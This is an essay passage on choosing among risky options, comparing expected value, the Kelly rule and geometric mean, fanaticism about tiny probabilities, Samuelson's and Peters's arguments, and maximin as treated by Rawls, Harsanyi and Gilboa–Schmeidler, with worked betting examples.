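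Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen's objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not measure well-being. In her view, before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not settle how much larger one difference in well-being is than another. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility provides one way to settle it, so Harsanyi could adopt that measure and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on it. Sen's objection is then only about the meaning of words.

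If Greaves is right, the defence succeeds, but the sum can't be used to argue that people are too cautious about their own lives, because it is linear in a quantity that already includes each person's attitude to risk. If Sen is right, a linear utilitarian still has to show why welfare, measured in some other way, should count in proportion to its amount. Either way, the theorem doesn't support maximising expected money.

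The premises are also open to question. *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, a forum post, points out that the theorem applies only when probabilities are objective or agreed. Suppose two people bet their savings against each other because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. The bet looks good to both, but at least one of them is badly mistaken. A planner who doesn't share their beliefs has little reason to respect their agreement to bet. Many choices about the distant future involve such disagreements.

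### Betting everything on a small advantage

In the horse race, a gambler with an exponent of 1 puts all her money on one horse. Bleuler and colleagues prove that it should be the horse whose winning probability times its odds is largest. If several horses tie, she gains nothing by spreading her money among them.

Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. Each bet has an expected gain of 2 per cent, so to maximise her expected wealth she should stake all she has, and do the same again after every win. After ten tosses she has about a 1 in 840 chance of holding 1,024 times her original money, and otherwise she has nothing. Her expected wealth has risen by 22 per cent.

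A gambler has good reason to refuse this bet, because money isn't welfare, and losing her last dollar would hurt her far more than gaining another would help her. That reason doesn't apply when the numbers already measure welfare or lives. A linear utilitarian who could stake all the welfare in the world on this coin would have to accept, even if tails meant extinction.

### What a one per cent chance has to pay

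A less extreme gamble shows how much the exponent matters. A person has a 99 per cent chance of losing a tenth of what she has and a 1 per cent chance of ending up with y times her starting amount. The smallest acceptable y is the one that makes the mean equal to 1.

At p = 1 the condition is 0.01y + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1, so y is 10.9. At p = 0 it is y^0.01 × 0.9^0.99 = 1, so y is 0.9^−99, or about 34,000. At p = −1 the gamble is acceptable only if the average of the reciprocals is at most 1. The 99 per cent chance of loss already contributes 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, and the prize adds 0.01/y, so no prize is large enough.

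| Exponent p | What the prize must leave her with, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 37 |
| 0.25 | 163 |
| 0 | about 34,000 |
| −0.05 | about 2.7 million |
| −0.1 | no prize is enough |
| −1 | no prize is enough |

The arithmetic mean's answer (p = 1) would suit a company with hundreds of independent projects, each using a tiny share of its funds. It is harder to recommend to a family that would stake a tenth of its savings and can try only once. But the geometric mean's answer (p = 0) is also hard to accept, since few people would turn down a 1 per cent chance of a thousand times their wealth at this price.

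If the chance of winning the prize falls to one in a million, the prize must leave the person with about 100,000 times her starting amount at p = 1. At p = 0, the multiple has more than 45,000 digits, which is larger than any real prize could provide.

### The St Petersburg game

The game in Russell's proof, which pays 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on, is known as the St Petersburg game. Each possible prize adds 1 dollar to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite sum for a ticket, even though it has a three-quarters chance of paying 4 dollars or less.

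Real games have a maximum payout. If the bank can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars, a little over a billion, the expected value is only 31 dollars. The limit solves the practical problem for money, but the underlying problem remains because a linear utilitarian may believe that total welfare has no upper limit.

An infinite expected value also makes a person's choices inconsistent over time. Any prize she wins is finite, so she knows in advance that once she learns what her ticket pays, she will give up the prize and pay a fee for a fresh ticket. If she could have taken the fresh ticket at the start, she ends up paying for a ticket she could have had for free.

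With the geometric mean, a person who has 1,000 dollars should value the original game at about 11 dollars. But in 1934 Karl Menger showed that larger prizes bring the problem back for any utility function without an upper limit. If the prizes multiply her wealth by e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on, each one adds 1 to the expected logarithm. Similar prizes cause the problem for any exponent of 0 or more, but not for negative exponents, because their utility has an upper limit.

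### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Expected value can lead to similar conclusions with only two possible outcomes. In a case Wilkinson calls Dyson's Wager, a donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity, which would certainly prevent one death, or to research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

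The problem arises even when all values are finite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability p above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a chance p of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because the gamble ranks higher whenever V exceeds v/p.

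Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about low probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clear mistakes, but they concern risks that people meet in ordinary life, so they don't show that ignoring a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is also a mistake.

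The argument that risk averages out across many decision-makers is also weak here. Whether positronium computing can work depends partly on the structure of the universe, which is the same for every donor, so a million donations would mostly succeed or fail together.

### Putting a limit on utility

Many economists avoid these conclusions by maximising the expectation of a utility function with an upper limit. For example, the utility of saving n lives could be n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 1. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving lives then adds almost nothing to expected utility, however many lives it would save. This rule still maximises expected utility, but utility is no longer linear in the number of lives saved.

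With this function, a 90 per cent chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain. If both options save 10,000 times as many people, the sure option is better, and the change comes when it saves 4,000 people. Wilkinson thinks this change is unjustified if each life has the same value, since the two choices have the same structure. It makes sense to value further dollars less because they become less useful, but on his view the millionth life saved is worth as much as the first, while this function makes it worth about a million times less.

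A bounded utility function also makes decisions depend again on people they don't affect, because the value of saving someone varies with how much value the world already contains. Raising the bound reduces both problems in ordinary cases, but it lets outcomes with smaller probabilities dominate a decision.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton and others propose ignoring any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. But what gets ignored then depends on how people divide the risks. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a factory has 1,000 separate faults, each with a one in two million chance of causing a disaster. Someone who considers the faults one at a time ignores them all, but together they have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster.

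One defence of ignoring probabilities below a threshold is that people can't estimate probabilities exactly, so a rule should allow a small margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that the threshold would then need its own margin. Adding that margin would double the threshold, and repeating the step would eventually let people ignore everything.

### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson would rather accept fanaticism, and he argues for it without assuming expected value. In one of his arguments, saving one life for certain seems worse than a 99.9999 per cent chance of saving ten billion, which seems worse than a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more, and so on. After about 230 million such steps, the chance of success has fallen to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure rescue.

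He admits that someone could reject one of the steps, so he adds a dilemma. Anyone who denies fanaticism must either let the ranking change when every value is multiplied by the same amount, as in the example with 4,000 people, or accept a sharp break between two probabilities. There, no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one, although the two probabilities can be as close as we like.

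The geometric mean has a break of this kind if failure scores zero, because a sure gain of any size then beats a 99.9999 per cent chance of any prize. If failure scores above zero, a large enough prize can outweigh any loss, as in the earlier example where the prize had to leave her with 34,000 times her wealth. Wilkinson's arguments therefore count more against negative exponents than in favour of an exponent of exactly 1.

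Other philosophers think the choice is less stark. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some arguments for fanaticism work only against less plausible versions of the moderate view, while others raise difficulties that fanatics face too. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) defends an intermediate position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

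Accepting fanaticism also creates a practical problem that Wilkinson's arguments don't solve. Nobody can tell from evidence whether the positronium research has a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ or 1 in 10¹⁰³, but the difference changes its expected value a thousandfold for any finite prize. A donor who follows expected value in such cases will fund whichever project has the most optimistic guess about its chances.

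## Using the geometric mean, or the Kelly rule

If a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, someone who maximises expected money stakes everything they have, while someone who follows the Kelly rule stakes 2 per cent of it. Both take the bet and differ only in how much they stake, and bettors mostly use the geometric mean to choose that amount.

### Deriving the stake

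Suppose a bet wins with probability q and pays a profit of b dollars for each dollar staked, and otherwise loses the stake. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of her money multiplies it by 1 + bf if she wins and by 1 − f if she loses. The logarithm of the geometric mean is

g(f) = q ln(1 + bf) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

At the best stake, a slightly larger one would add as much in the winning future as it takes away in the losing one:

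qb/(1 + bf) = (1 − q)/(1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly formula:

f = q − (1 − q)/b

For a fair coin that pays 10 to 1, the stake is 0.5 − 0.5/10, or 45 per cent. Heads multiplies the gambler's money by 5.5 and tails by 0.55, so the geometric mean is √3.025, and her money grows by about 74 per cent a toss in the long run. At even money the formula reduces to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which gives the 2 per cent. If the result is zero or less, she should not bet. The stake reaches 100 per cent only if winning is certain, because a total loss would make the geometric mean zero.

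Kelly stakes can still be alarming. Two losses in a row on the 10-to-1 coin, which happen a quarter of the time, leave the gambler with 30 per cent of her money.

If a losing bet takes only a fraction a of the stake, the same steps give f = q/a − (1 − q)/b. The coin that turns a dollar into 1.50 or 0.60 has a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, so she should bet 0.5/0.4 − 0.5/0.5 = 25 per cent of her money on it.

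### A hundred rounds of the same coin

Suppose she bets the same share f of her money on every toss and keeps the rest in cash. One head and one tail together multiply her money by (1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f), which equals 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f². This product is highest at f = 0.25 and falls back to 1 at f = 0.5. If f is above 0.5, her money shrinks in the long run, even though every toss has a positive expected gain.

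| Share exposed | Long-run growth a round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.47% | 1.86 | 1.59 | 82% |
| 25% | 0.62% | 3.46 | 1.86 | 69% |
| 37.5% | 0.47% | 6.41 | 1.59 | 62% |
| 50% | 0 | 11.8 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 100% | −5.1% | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |

The mean rises with every increase in exposure, so an expected-value maximiser exposes everything. The median peaks at the Kelly share, and at full exposure the mean is about 25,000 times the median. More than half of that mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which have about 1 chance in 60,000. Half the time, the maximiser ends with half a cent or less for each dollar she started with.

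### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly considered a gambler who reinvests her winnings in a series of independent bets with known probabilities. If she stakes the same fraction of her wealth each time, the share of bets she wins converges to the probability of winning, by the law of large numbers. Her long-run growth rate therefore equals, with probability one, the expected logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies her wealth. The Kelly fraction maximizes this expected logarithm, so a gambler who stakes it will "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of anyone who stakes a different fraction.

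For this result, Kelly compared his gambler only with others who also bet in a fixed way, and he left open whether she would beat people who vary their bets. He also conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

Breiman proved those theorems in 1961, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. He allowed the rival to change her stakes in any way, including in response to past results. He assumed independent repetitions of one game with finitely many outcomes and known probabilities, and infinitely divisible money. He proved results of two kinds.

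One concerns the size of the fortune. The ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's converges to a finite limit with probability one, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1. If the rival's bets fall short in expected logarithm by amounts that add up to infinity, the ratio goes to zero, provided that the rival never risks losing everything on a single bet. With the coin, if the rival takes full exposure, each head multiplies the ratio by 4/3 and each tail multiplies it by 2/3. The expected ratio therefore stays at 1 however long they play, even though the ratio itself almost surely goes to zero.

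The other result concerns the time needed to reach a goal. As the goal grows, the rival's expected delay approaches her total shortfall in the expected logarithm of wealth, divided by the Kelly growth rate. This requires that the possible changes in the logarithm are not all multiples of a single number. For example, someone who exposes half her money to the coin for ten rounds and then switches to the Kelly share will take, on average, about ten rounds longer than the Kelly gambler to reach a large goal. For smaller goals, Breiman proved only that the Kelly gambler's expected time exceeds any rival's by less than a fixed amount.

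Thorp (1975) restates these results for portfolio managers whose opportunities are independent from one period to the next. But the Kelly rule's long-run advantage can take many rounds to appear. After 100 rounds of the coin, a Kelly gambler has a 96 per cent chance of being ahead of someone who exposes everything, but only a 62 per cent chance of being ahead of someone who exposes half the Kelly share. The second chance would reach 90 per cent after about 2,100 rounds.

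### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted these theorems but denied that they show how people should bet. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he argued that a person whose utility is a power of wealth should not follow the Kelly rule, no matter how many rounds there are.

The proof is short for someone who exposes the same share each time. Because the rounds are independent, the expectation of a product of powers is the product of their expectations. The certainty equivalent of n rounds is therefore the certainty equivalent of one round raised to the power n, so the best share for one round is also the best for a thousand. For a gambler with an exponent of 0.5, the best exposure to the coin is 50 per cent. Over 100 rounds, she values that exposure at 3.46 times her starting money and the Kelly exposure at only 2.54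 times. Adding more rounds widens the gap. She accepts that a Kelly gambler will almost certainly finish ahead of her, because she gains so much in the runs where she finishes ahead.

Samuelson made the same concession in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), first published in 1979. He wrote that the probability of the Kelly investor beating him approaches one as the number of plays grows, but he thought this was the wrong test. An earlier article, *Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrates the point with the St Petersburg game. Whatever a person pays for each ticket, he will almost certainly come out as far ahead as he likes if he plays often enough. Under a rule based only on the chance of ending ahead, paying a million dollars a ticket would be acceptable.

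This is a sound objection to the claim that everyone should follow the Kelly rule. Being almost surely ahead does not determine how far ahead or behind a person ends up, and a person may care about that. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly investing but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He lists maximising the median among the rule's good properties. This is an attraction, but the median also does not reflect how bad the worse half of the results are.

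But the objection doesn't show that anyone should have an exponent of 0.5. Fight Finance, a teaching site, describes a gamble from Samuelson's 1971 article that turns a dollar into 2.70 or 0.30 with equal probability. Its geometric mean is 0.90, but at an exponent of 0.5 it is worth exactly 1.20. Someone with that exponent would value 100 rounds, staking everything each time, at about 83 million dollars for each dollar she starts with, although the median result is less than a hundredth of a cent. Anyone who finds this valuation absurd has an exponent below 0.5, at least over such a wide range of wealth.

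### Which runs drive the other exponents

In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) explain where such valuations come from. They study an investor who chooses a policy once and follows it over a long horizon, and ask which share of good rounds contributes most to her expected utility. As the horizon grows, each share becomes rarer at some exponential rate, while the utility it yields also changes exponentially, so in the long run a single share outweighs all the others. At an exponent of 0, this is the typical share. It is higher than the typical share for positive exponents and lower for negative ones.

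With the coin, an exponent of 0.5 puts nearly all the weight on runs in which about 55.6 per cent of tosses land heads. The chance of that many heads in 1,000 rounds is less than 1 in 4,000, and it keeps falling as the number of rounds grows. At an exponent of −1, the corresponding share is 47.2 per cent. Eden and colleagues prove that the best portfolio at any such exponent is the Kelly portfolio for someone who takes the distorted share as the true probability. A Kelly gambler who wrongly thought that heads had a 55.6 per cent chance would expose half her money, which is also the best fraction at an exponent of 0.5.

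Strangely, over a long enough horizon, the investor should refuse to pay even a small fixed percentage of her money every round to learn in advance exactly what share of the tosses will land heads. This holds at every exponent covered by the theorem. She has already chosen the best policy for the one share that dominates her expected utility, so learning the true share adds too little to cover the fee. People who would pay for such a forecast may not want to evaluate long horizons by a power mean.

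Eden and colleagues also consider investors whose utility has no limit in either direction, such as w − 1/w for wealth w. Such an investor fears ruin and hopes for enormous wealth. She does best to split her money at the start between two Kelly portfolios, one for an optimistic belief and one for a pessimistic belief, which is behaviour that a single exponent can't produce.

They take no position on whether people ought to respond to such unlikely runs. If people should not, the result favours the Kelly rule, but the case is much stronger against exponents above 0 than against those moderately below it. An exponent of −1 lowers the coin's long-run growth from 0.62 to 0.47 per cent a round but greatly reduces risk, while an exponent of 0.5 eliminates the growth and adds risk.

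### When the number of bets is small

Someone with a deadline may have reason to abandon the Kelly rule. Suppose a woman has 1,000 dollars, needs 2,000, and can bet three times at even money with a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet. The Kelly stake is 20 per cent of her money, so even three wins leave her with only 1,728 dollars. Breiman solved this problem for coin tosses. Under his solution, she can stake 500 dollars first. If she wins, she stakes 500 again, and if she loses that second bet, she stakes her remaining 1,000. If she loses the first bet, she stakes everything on each of the other two. Her chance of reaching 2,000 dollars is 64.8 per cent, compared with zero under the Kelly rule.

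Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, study a similar problem for a gambler who splits her money across horses in the same proportions every race. They look for the split most likely to reach her target growth rate, using approximations that improve with the number of races. The best split is a mixture of the true chances and the chances implied by the odds. It belongs to the same family that Bleuler and colleagues derived from power means, so the gambler can choose a split by setting either a target growth rate or an exponent.

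In the race where the favourite has a 60 per cent chance and both horses pay 2, a gambler using an exponent of 0.5 puts 9/13 of her money on the favourite. If the favourite wins nine of 13 races, she ends with 2.68 times her starting money, whereas Kelly stakes would give her 2.11 times. If she wants to multiply her money by at least 2.5 in 13 races, the bolder 9/13 split gives her a 35 per cent chance, the best any fixed split can offer, and the Kelly split gives her 17 per cent. But the bolder split does worse in ordinary runs. If the favourite wins seven races, it leaves her with 53 per cent of her starting money, while the Kelly split leaves her with 94 per cent.

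Arcos and colleagues present this as a way to resolve the dispute between Kelly's followers and Samuelson. It connects the two approaches, and a bettor may find a target easier to state than an exponent, but she still has to decide which target is worth the risk. They also suggest that expected utility is poorly suited to a small number of bets, because averages are most meaningful over many trials. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about preferences between single options, so the case for expected utility doesn't depend on repeating a bet.

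### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters has argued that the way wealth changes over time, rather than personal taste, should determine the exponent. A quantity is ergodic, roughly, if its average over many people at one moment equals its average for one person over a long time. When people keep betting their wealth on the coin, their wealth is not ergodic, because the average over people rises while nearly every individual's wealth shrinks.

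Peters and Gell-Mann recommend finding a function of wealth whose changes have the same average across people as over time, and then maximising the expected change in that function. If each round multiplies wealth by a random factor, the function is the logarithm, and the rule is Kelly's. If each round adds a random amount that doesn't depend on wealth, the function is wealth itself, and the rule is expected value. The exponent is therefore 0 for everyone in the first setting and 1 for everyone in the second. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's choices shifted in this direction between the two settings.

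On this account, Bernoulli's formula was right but his reason for it was wrong. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* notes that Bernoulli also accepted Gabriel Cramer's square-root utility, which doesn't measure growth over time. Peters objects that the freedom to choose a utility function can justify reckless behaviour. The objection has some force, since the square root corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, and choosing by that exponent exposes half of a person's money to the coin for no long-run growth.

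Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied for the economists in 2020 that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. They are right about the axioms, none of which involves time or repetition. Economists who reject a gamble because of its risk are averaging utility, not confusing an average over people with an average over time.

Time-average growth may not be all that a person should care about. Suppose she can choose between a sure return of 0.62 per cent a round and a Kelly exposure to the coin with the same long-run growth. After 100 rounds, the sure return gives her 1.86 times her money. The coin gives the same median but a 31 per cent chance of a loss. Growth theory ranks the two as equal. If she retires after 100 rounds, she may well prefer the sure return, and it is hard to see what mistake she would be making. Growth theory does show that a favourable bet can ruin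 almost everyone who keeps taking it at full size, which people with long horizons often overlook, but it does not show that everyone must be indifferent between these two options.

### A bargain among possible selves

Another defence of the Kelly rule doesn't depend on repetition. Scott Garrabrant uses the name "geometric rationality" for methods that maximise a geometric expectation, including Kelly betting and Nash bargaining (*Geometric Rationality*, 2022). Nash bargaining divides gains between parties by maximising the product of what each receives above what they would get without an agreement.

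In Garrabrant's argument, the parties are one person's possible future selves. In the 60–40 horse race, the self in the future where the favourite wins wants all the money on the favourite, and the self in the future where the outsider wins wants it all on the outsider. Maximising expected value gives the likelier self everything she wants and leaves the other with nothing, which Garrabrant likens to a tyranny of the majority. A fairer arrangement gives each self a share of the money equal to her probability and lets her bet it as she likes. That puts 60 per cent on the favourite and 40 per cent on the outsider, which are the Kelly stakes. Weighted Nash bargaining gives the same answer, because (2b)^0.6 · (2 − 2b)^0.4 is largest when b, the share bet on the favourite, is 0.6.

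This argument has an advantage over the growth theorems, because it applies to a bet that a person can make only once. It also explains why someone might feel that staking everything on a 51 per cent chance neglects the other 49 per cent. But the result depends on what the selves would get if they failed to agree. The calculation above assumes they would get nothing. It seems at least as natural to assume that there would be no bet and each self would keep the original dollar. The self for whom the 10-to-1 coin lands tails would then veto any stake, since she could only lose from it, and bargaining would lead to the same refusal as judging by the worst case.

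The possible selves also differ from people who bargain with one another, because only one self will ever exist to complain about its share. A person may still want to treat every self fairly, but someone who maximises expected value can say that she has already weighted each one by its probability. The bargain describes an attitude to risk that many people share, but it gives others little reason to adopt that attitude.

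### Wrong odds, linked bets and overbetting

All the growth results assume that the gambler knows the probabilities. Suppose she thinks an even-money bet has a 60 per cent chance of winning when the true chance is 55 per cent. She stakes 20 per cent of her money, twice the correct amount, and her long-run growth falls from 0.5 per cent a bet to almost zero. When the advantage is small, staking twice the Kelly amount removes roughly all the growth, and staking more than that loses money in the long run. When winning and losing are equally likely, the stake at which growth reaches zero is exactly twice the Kelly amount. It is 50 per cent for the 1.5/0.6 coin and 90 per cent for the coin that pays 10 to 1.

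A gambler who is unsure of a probability can use the average of the probabilities she thinks possible, because the expected logarithm for a single bet depends only on that average. But people bet when their estimate is higher than the bookmaker's, and this happens most often when they have overestimated. Their estimates for the bets they make therefore tend to be too optimistic.

Linked bets have a similar effect. If two copies of the 1.5/0.6 coin land independently, the best exposure is just under 25 per cent to each, and the growth rate nearly doubles. If they always land the same way, the best total exposure is 25 per cent. Someone who puts 25 per cent on each of the two linked coins has no long-run growth, and with 25 per cent on each of four she loses about 5 per cent a round. Investments that usually move separately can become linked during a crisis.

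If good rounds tend to follow good rounds and bad rounds tend to follow bad ones, the typical growth rate stays the same, but unusually bad sequences become more common. Eden and colleagues show that this makes the prospect worse for anyone with a negative exponent. It does not affect the Kelly rule's evaluation as long as the long-run frequencies stay the same.

### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

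Many bettors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, often half, and keep the rest in cash. Thorp (2006) devotes a section to the case for this practice. Under the small-stakes approximation, exposing a share f of wealth gives long-run growth of about fm − f²v/2, where m is the expected gain per dollar exposed and v is its variance. Growth is highest at f = m/v. Staking a fraction c of that share keeps a fraction c(2 − c) of the maximum growth, so half-Kelly keeps three quarters of it while halving the size of the swings.

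Overbetting by the same margin does not have this benefit. In the table for 100 rounds, exposures of 12.5 and 37.5 per cent have equal growth and equal medians, but the chance of ending at or below the starting amount is 18 per cent with the smaller exposure and 38 per cent with the larger. A bettor who is unsure where growth peaks should therefore aim below the peak.

For an even-money bet that the gambler thinks has a 60 per cent chance, half-Kelly is a stake of 10 per cent. Its long-run growth depends on the true chance:

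| True chance of winning | Growth a bet at full Kelly (20%) | Growth a bet at half-Kelly (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | −2.0% | −0.5% |

Half-Kelly costs her half a percentage point if she is right and saves the same amount if she is wrong by five points.

Half-Kelly also makes deep losses much less likely. With a Kelly exposure to the coin, the expected value of 1 divided by her wealth stays constant from round to round, since 0.5/1.125 + 0.5/0.9 = 1. Halving her wealth doubles 1 divided by her wealth, so the chance that her wealth ever falls to half its starting value can't exceed 1/2, and the actual chance is close to that. At half-Kelly, the expected value of 1 divided by the cube of her wealth stays nearly constant. Halving her wealth multiplies this quantity by eight, so the limit is about 1/8.

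A bettor can also reach these stakes by lowering the exponent. An exponent of p multiplies the deduction for risk, f²v/2, by 1 − p, so the best share becomes m/((1 − p)v). Betting a fraction c of the Kelly stake therefore corresponds to an exponent of 1 − 1/c, which is −1 (the harmonic mean) for half-Kelly and −3 for quarter-Kelly. For the 1.5/0.6 coin, the exact best exposure at an exponent of −1 is 12.46 per cent, almost the same as half-Kelly's 12.5.

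Half-Kelly no longer matches an exponent of −1 when a bet is large and lopsided. For the coin that pays 10 to 1, half-Kelly stakes 22.5 per cent, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.6, while the best stake at an exponent of −1 is only 16.4 per cent. Ziemba counts extremely large stakes on such favourable short-term opportunities among the Kelly rule's bad properties, and half-Kelly reduces these stakes by less than an exponent of −1 would.

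## Using the minimum, or maximin

Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, illustrates the rule with three decisions whose gains and losses, in dollars, depend on which of three circumstances holds.

| Decision | First circumstance | Second | Third | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −700 | 800 | 1,200 | −700 |
| B | −800 | 700 | 1,400 | −800 |
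| C | 500 | 600 | 800 | 500 |

Someone who follows maximin chooses C even if the first circumstance has only a one in a billion chance. If that circumstance were impossible, she would switch to A, whose worst outcome would then be 800 dollars. Someone who maximises expected money prefers B whenever the first circumstance has less than about a 21 per cent chance, if the second and third are equally likely.

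The minimum ignores probabilities because of how it combines groups of outcomes. The average of 1, 2 and 6 is 3, but replacing 1 and 2 with their average, 1.5, and averaging that with 6 gives 3.75. To get 3, one has to count the 1.5 twice. The minimum is 1 however one groups the numbers, so one doesn't need to track the weight of each group. This property is called associativity. *Consistency in collective decision-making under uncertainty* (Gonzalez and Huynh, 2026) uses a 1984 theorem that an associative rule must be either the minimum or the maximum if it is also continuous, never falls when an outcome improves, returns x when every outcome is x, and has a neutral value that makes no difference when added to a list.

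### Three worst cases to guard against

Wald applied the rule to candidate probability distributions, so it guards against the worst distribution, not the worst single result. Suppose an inspector must declare a machine sound or faulty, and either mistake costs the same. Her test misses 10 per cent of faulty machines and wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound ones, so those are her error rates if she always follows it. If she ignores one flag in eleven at random, both error rates become 18.2 per cent, and no other procedure has a lower worst rate.

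Hansen and Sargent show something similar in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*. In a choice between two statistical models, the worst-case rule makes the expected result the same under both. Bleuler and colleagues' cautious gambler similarly spreads her money so that every horse returns the same amount.

The inspector's error rate is now 18.2 per cent whatever share of the machines is faulty. That is useful if she has no idea what the share is. But if she knew that only one machine in a thousand was faulty, she could declare them all sound and be wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time.

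Rawls used maximin in an argument about justice. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position, and argued that they would judge each set of principles by the worst position they could end up in. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) later called the maximin criterion of fairness and the maximin rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that don't rely on the second. A person can therefore favour the worst-off in society without judging her own gambles by their worst outcomes.

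*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) applies the minimum to a set of plausible probabilities. It begins with a version of Ellsberg's experiment that has two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls, while urn B contains an unknown mix of the two colours. People are indifferent between the colours in each urn but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B can explain this, because it would have to give black and red each a chance below one half.

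Suppose instead that a person thinks urn B could contain anything from 40 to 60 black balls. She works out the expected utility of a bet for each possibility and uses the lowest. If utility is proportional to money, a bet that pays 100 dollars is worth 50 dollars with urn A and 40 dollars with urn B, whichever colour she picks. She can hedge by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back in urn B. Her chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, so the bet is again worth 50 dollars.

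The usual independence axiom rules out such a benefit from mixing two equally good bets. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace it with two weaker conditions. The first applies independence only when a person mixes both options with the same constant option, whose prospects don't depend on the unknown facts. The second requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. A person's preferences satisfy these two conditions, along with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a condition that improvements never hurt, exactly when the person maximises the lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities.

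The theorem doesn't determine how large that set should be, and its size can change the choice. If the chance of heads for the coin that pays 1.50 or 0.60 dollars could be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent, the lowest expected value is just over a dollar and the person should toss. If it could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, the lowest is 96 cents and she should keep her dollar. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares this rule with a stricter standard, by which a choice is objectively rational only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. With the range from 40 to 60 per cent, neither tossing nor keeping the dollar meets that standard, so the evidence doesn't decide between them, but the minimum rule still favours keeping the dollar.

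### Harsanyi's job in Chicago

The best-known objection to maximin is an example in Harsanyi (1975), *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. Someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an interesting and well-paid one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago to take the second job, and there is a very small chance that the plane will crash. The worst outcome of going is death, which is worse than having the tedious job, so under maximin she should stay, however small the chance of a crash and however much she prefers the job in Chicago.

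Harsanyi thought maximin highly irrational, and it is hard to disagree. He argued that it violates continuity, because it lets an event determine a choice no matter how small the event's probability becomes. He added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

The objection works against judging options by their worst outcome, but less well against Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If the traveller thinks the chance of a crash is somewhere between one in ten million and one in a million, she calculates with one in a million. Because she is cautious only about which probability to use, she can still fly if the Chicago job is good enough.

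Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but thought this happens only when it recommends roughly what expected utility would. He also saw a practical use for it in studies of taxation, because the results depend little on the exact shape of people's utility for money. In uncertain choices, too, someone who uses the minimum only has to rank the outcomes, so it makes no difference whether she measures them in dollars, logarithms of dollars or any other scale that keeps the same order. She avoids the earlier problems of choosing a zero and a unit, which is an advantage over every finite exponent.

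### When Rawls thought maximin reasonable

Rawls didn't recommend maximin for ordinary decisions. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances and gave three conditions, which he took from the economist William Fellner:

1. The person has strong reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
2. She cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that she could hardly accept.

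The flight to Chicago doesn't meet the first two conditions, because airlines have long safety records and the traveller cares a great deal about a better job. Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice would meet all three. They would know almost nothing about their likely place in society, his principles would guarantee them an acceptable minimum, and other principles might permit something like slavery.

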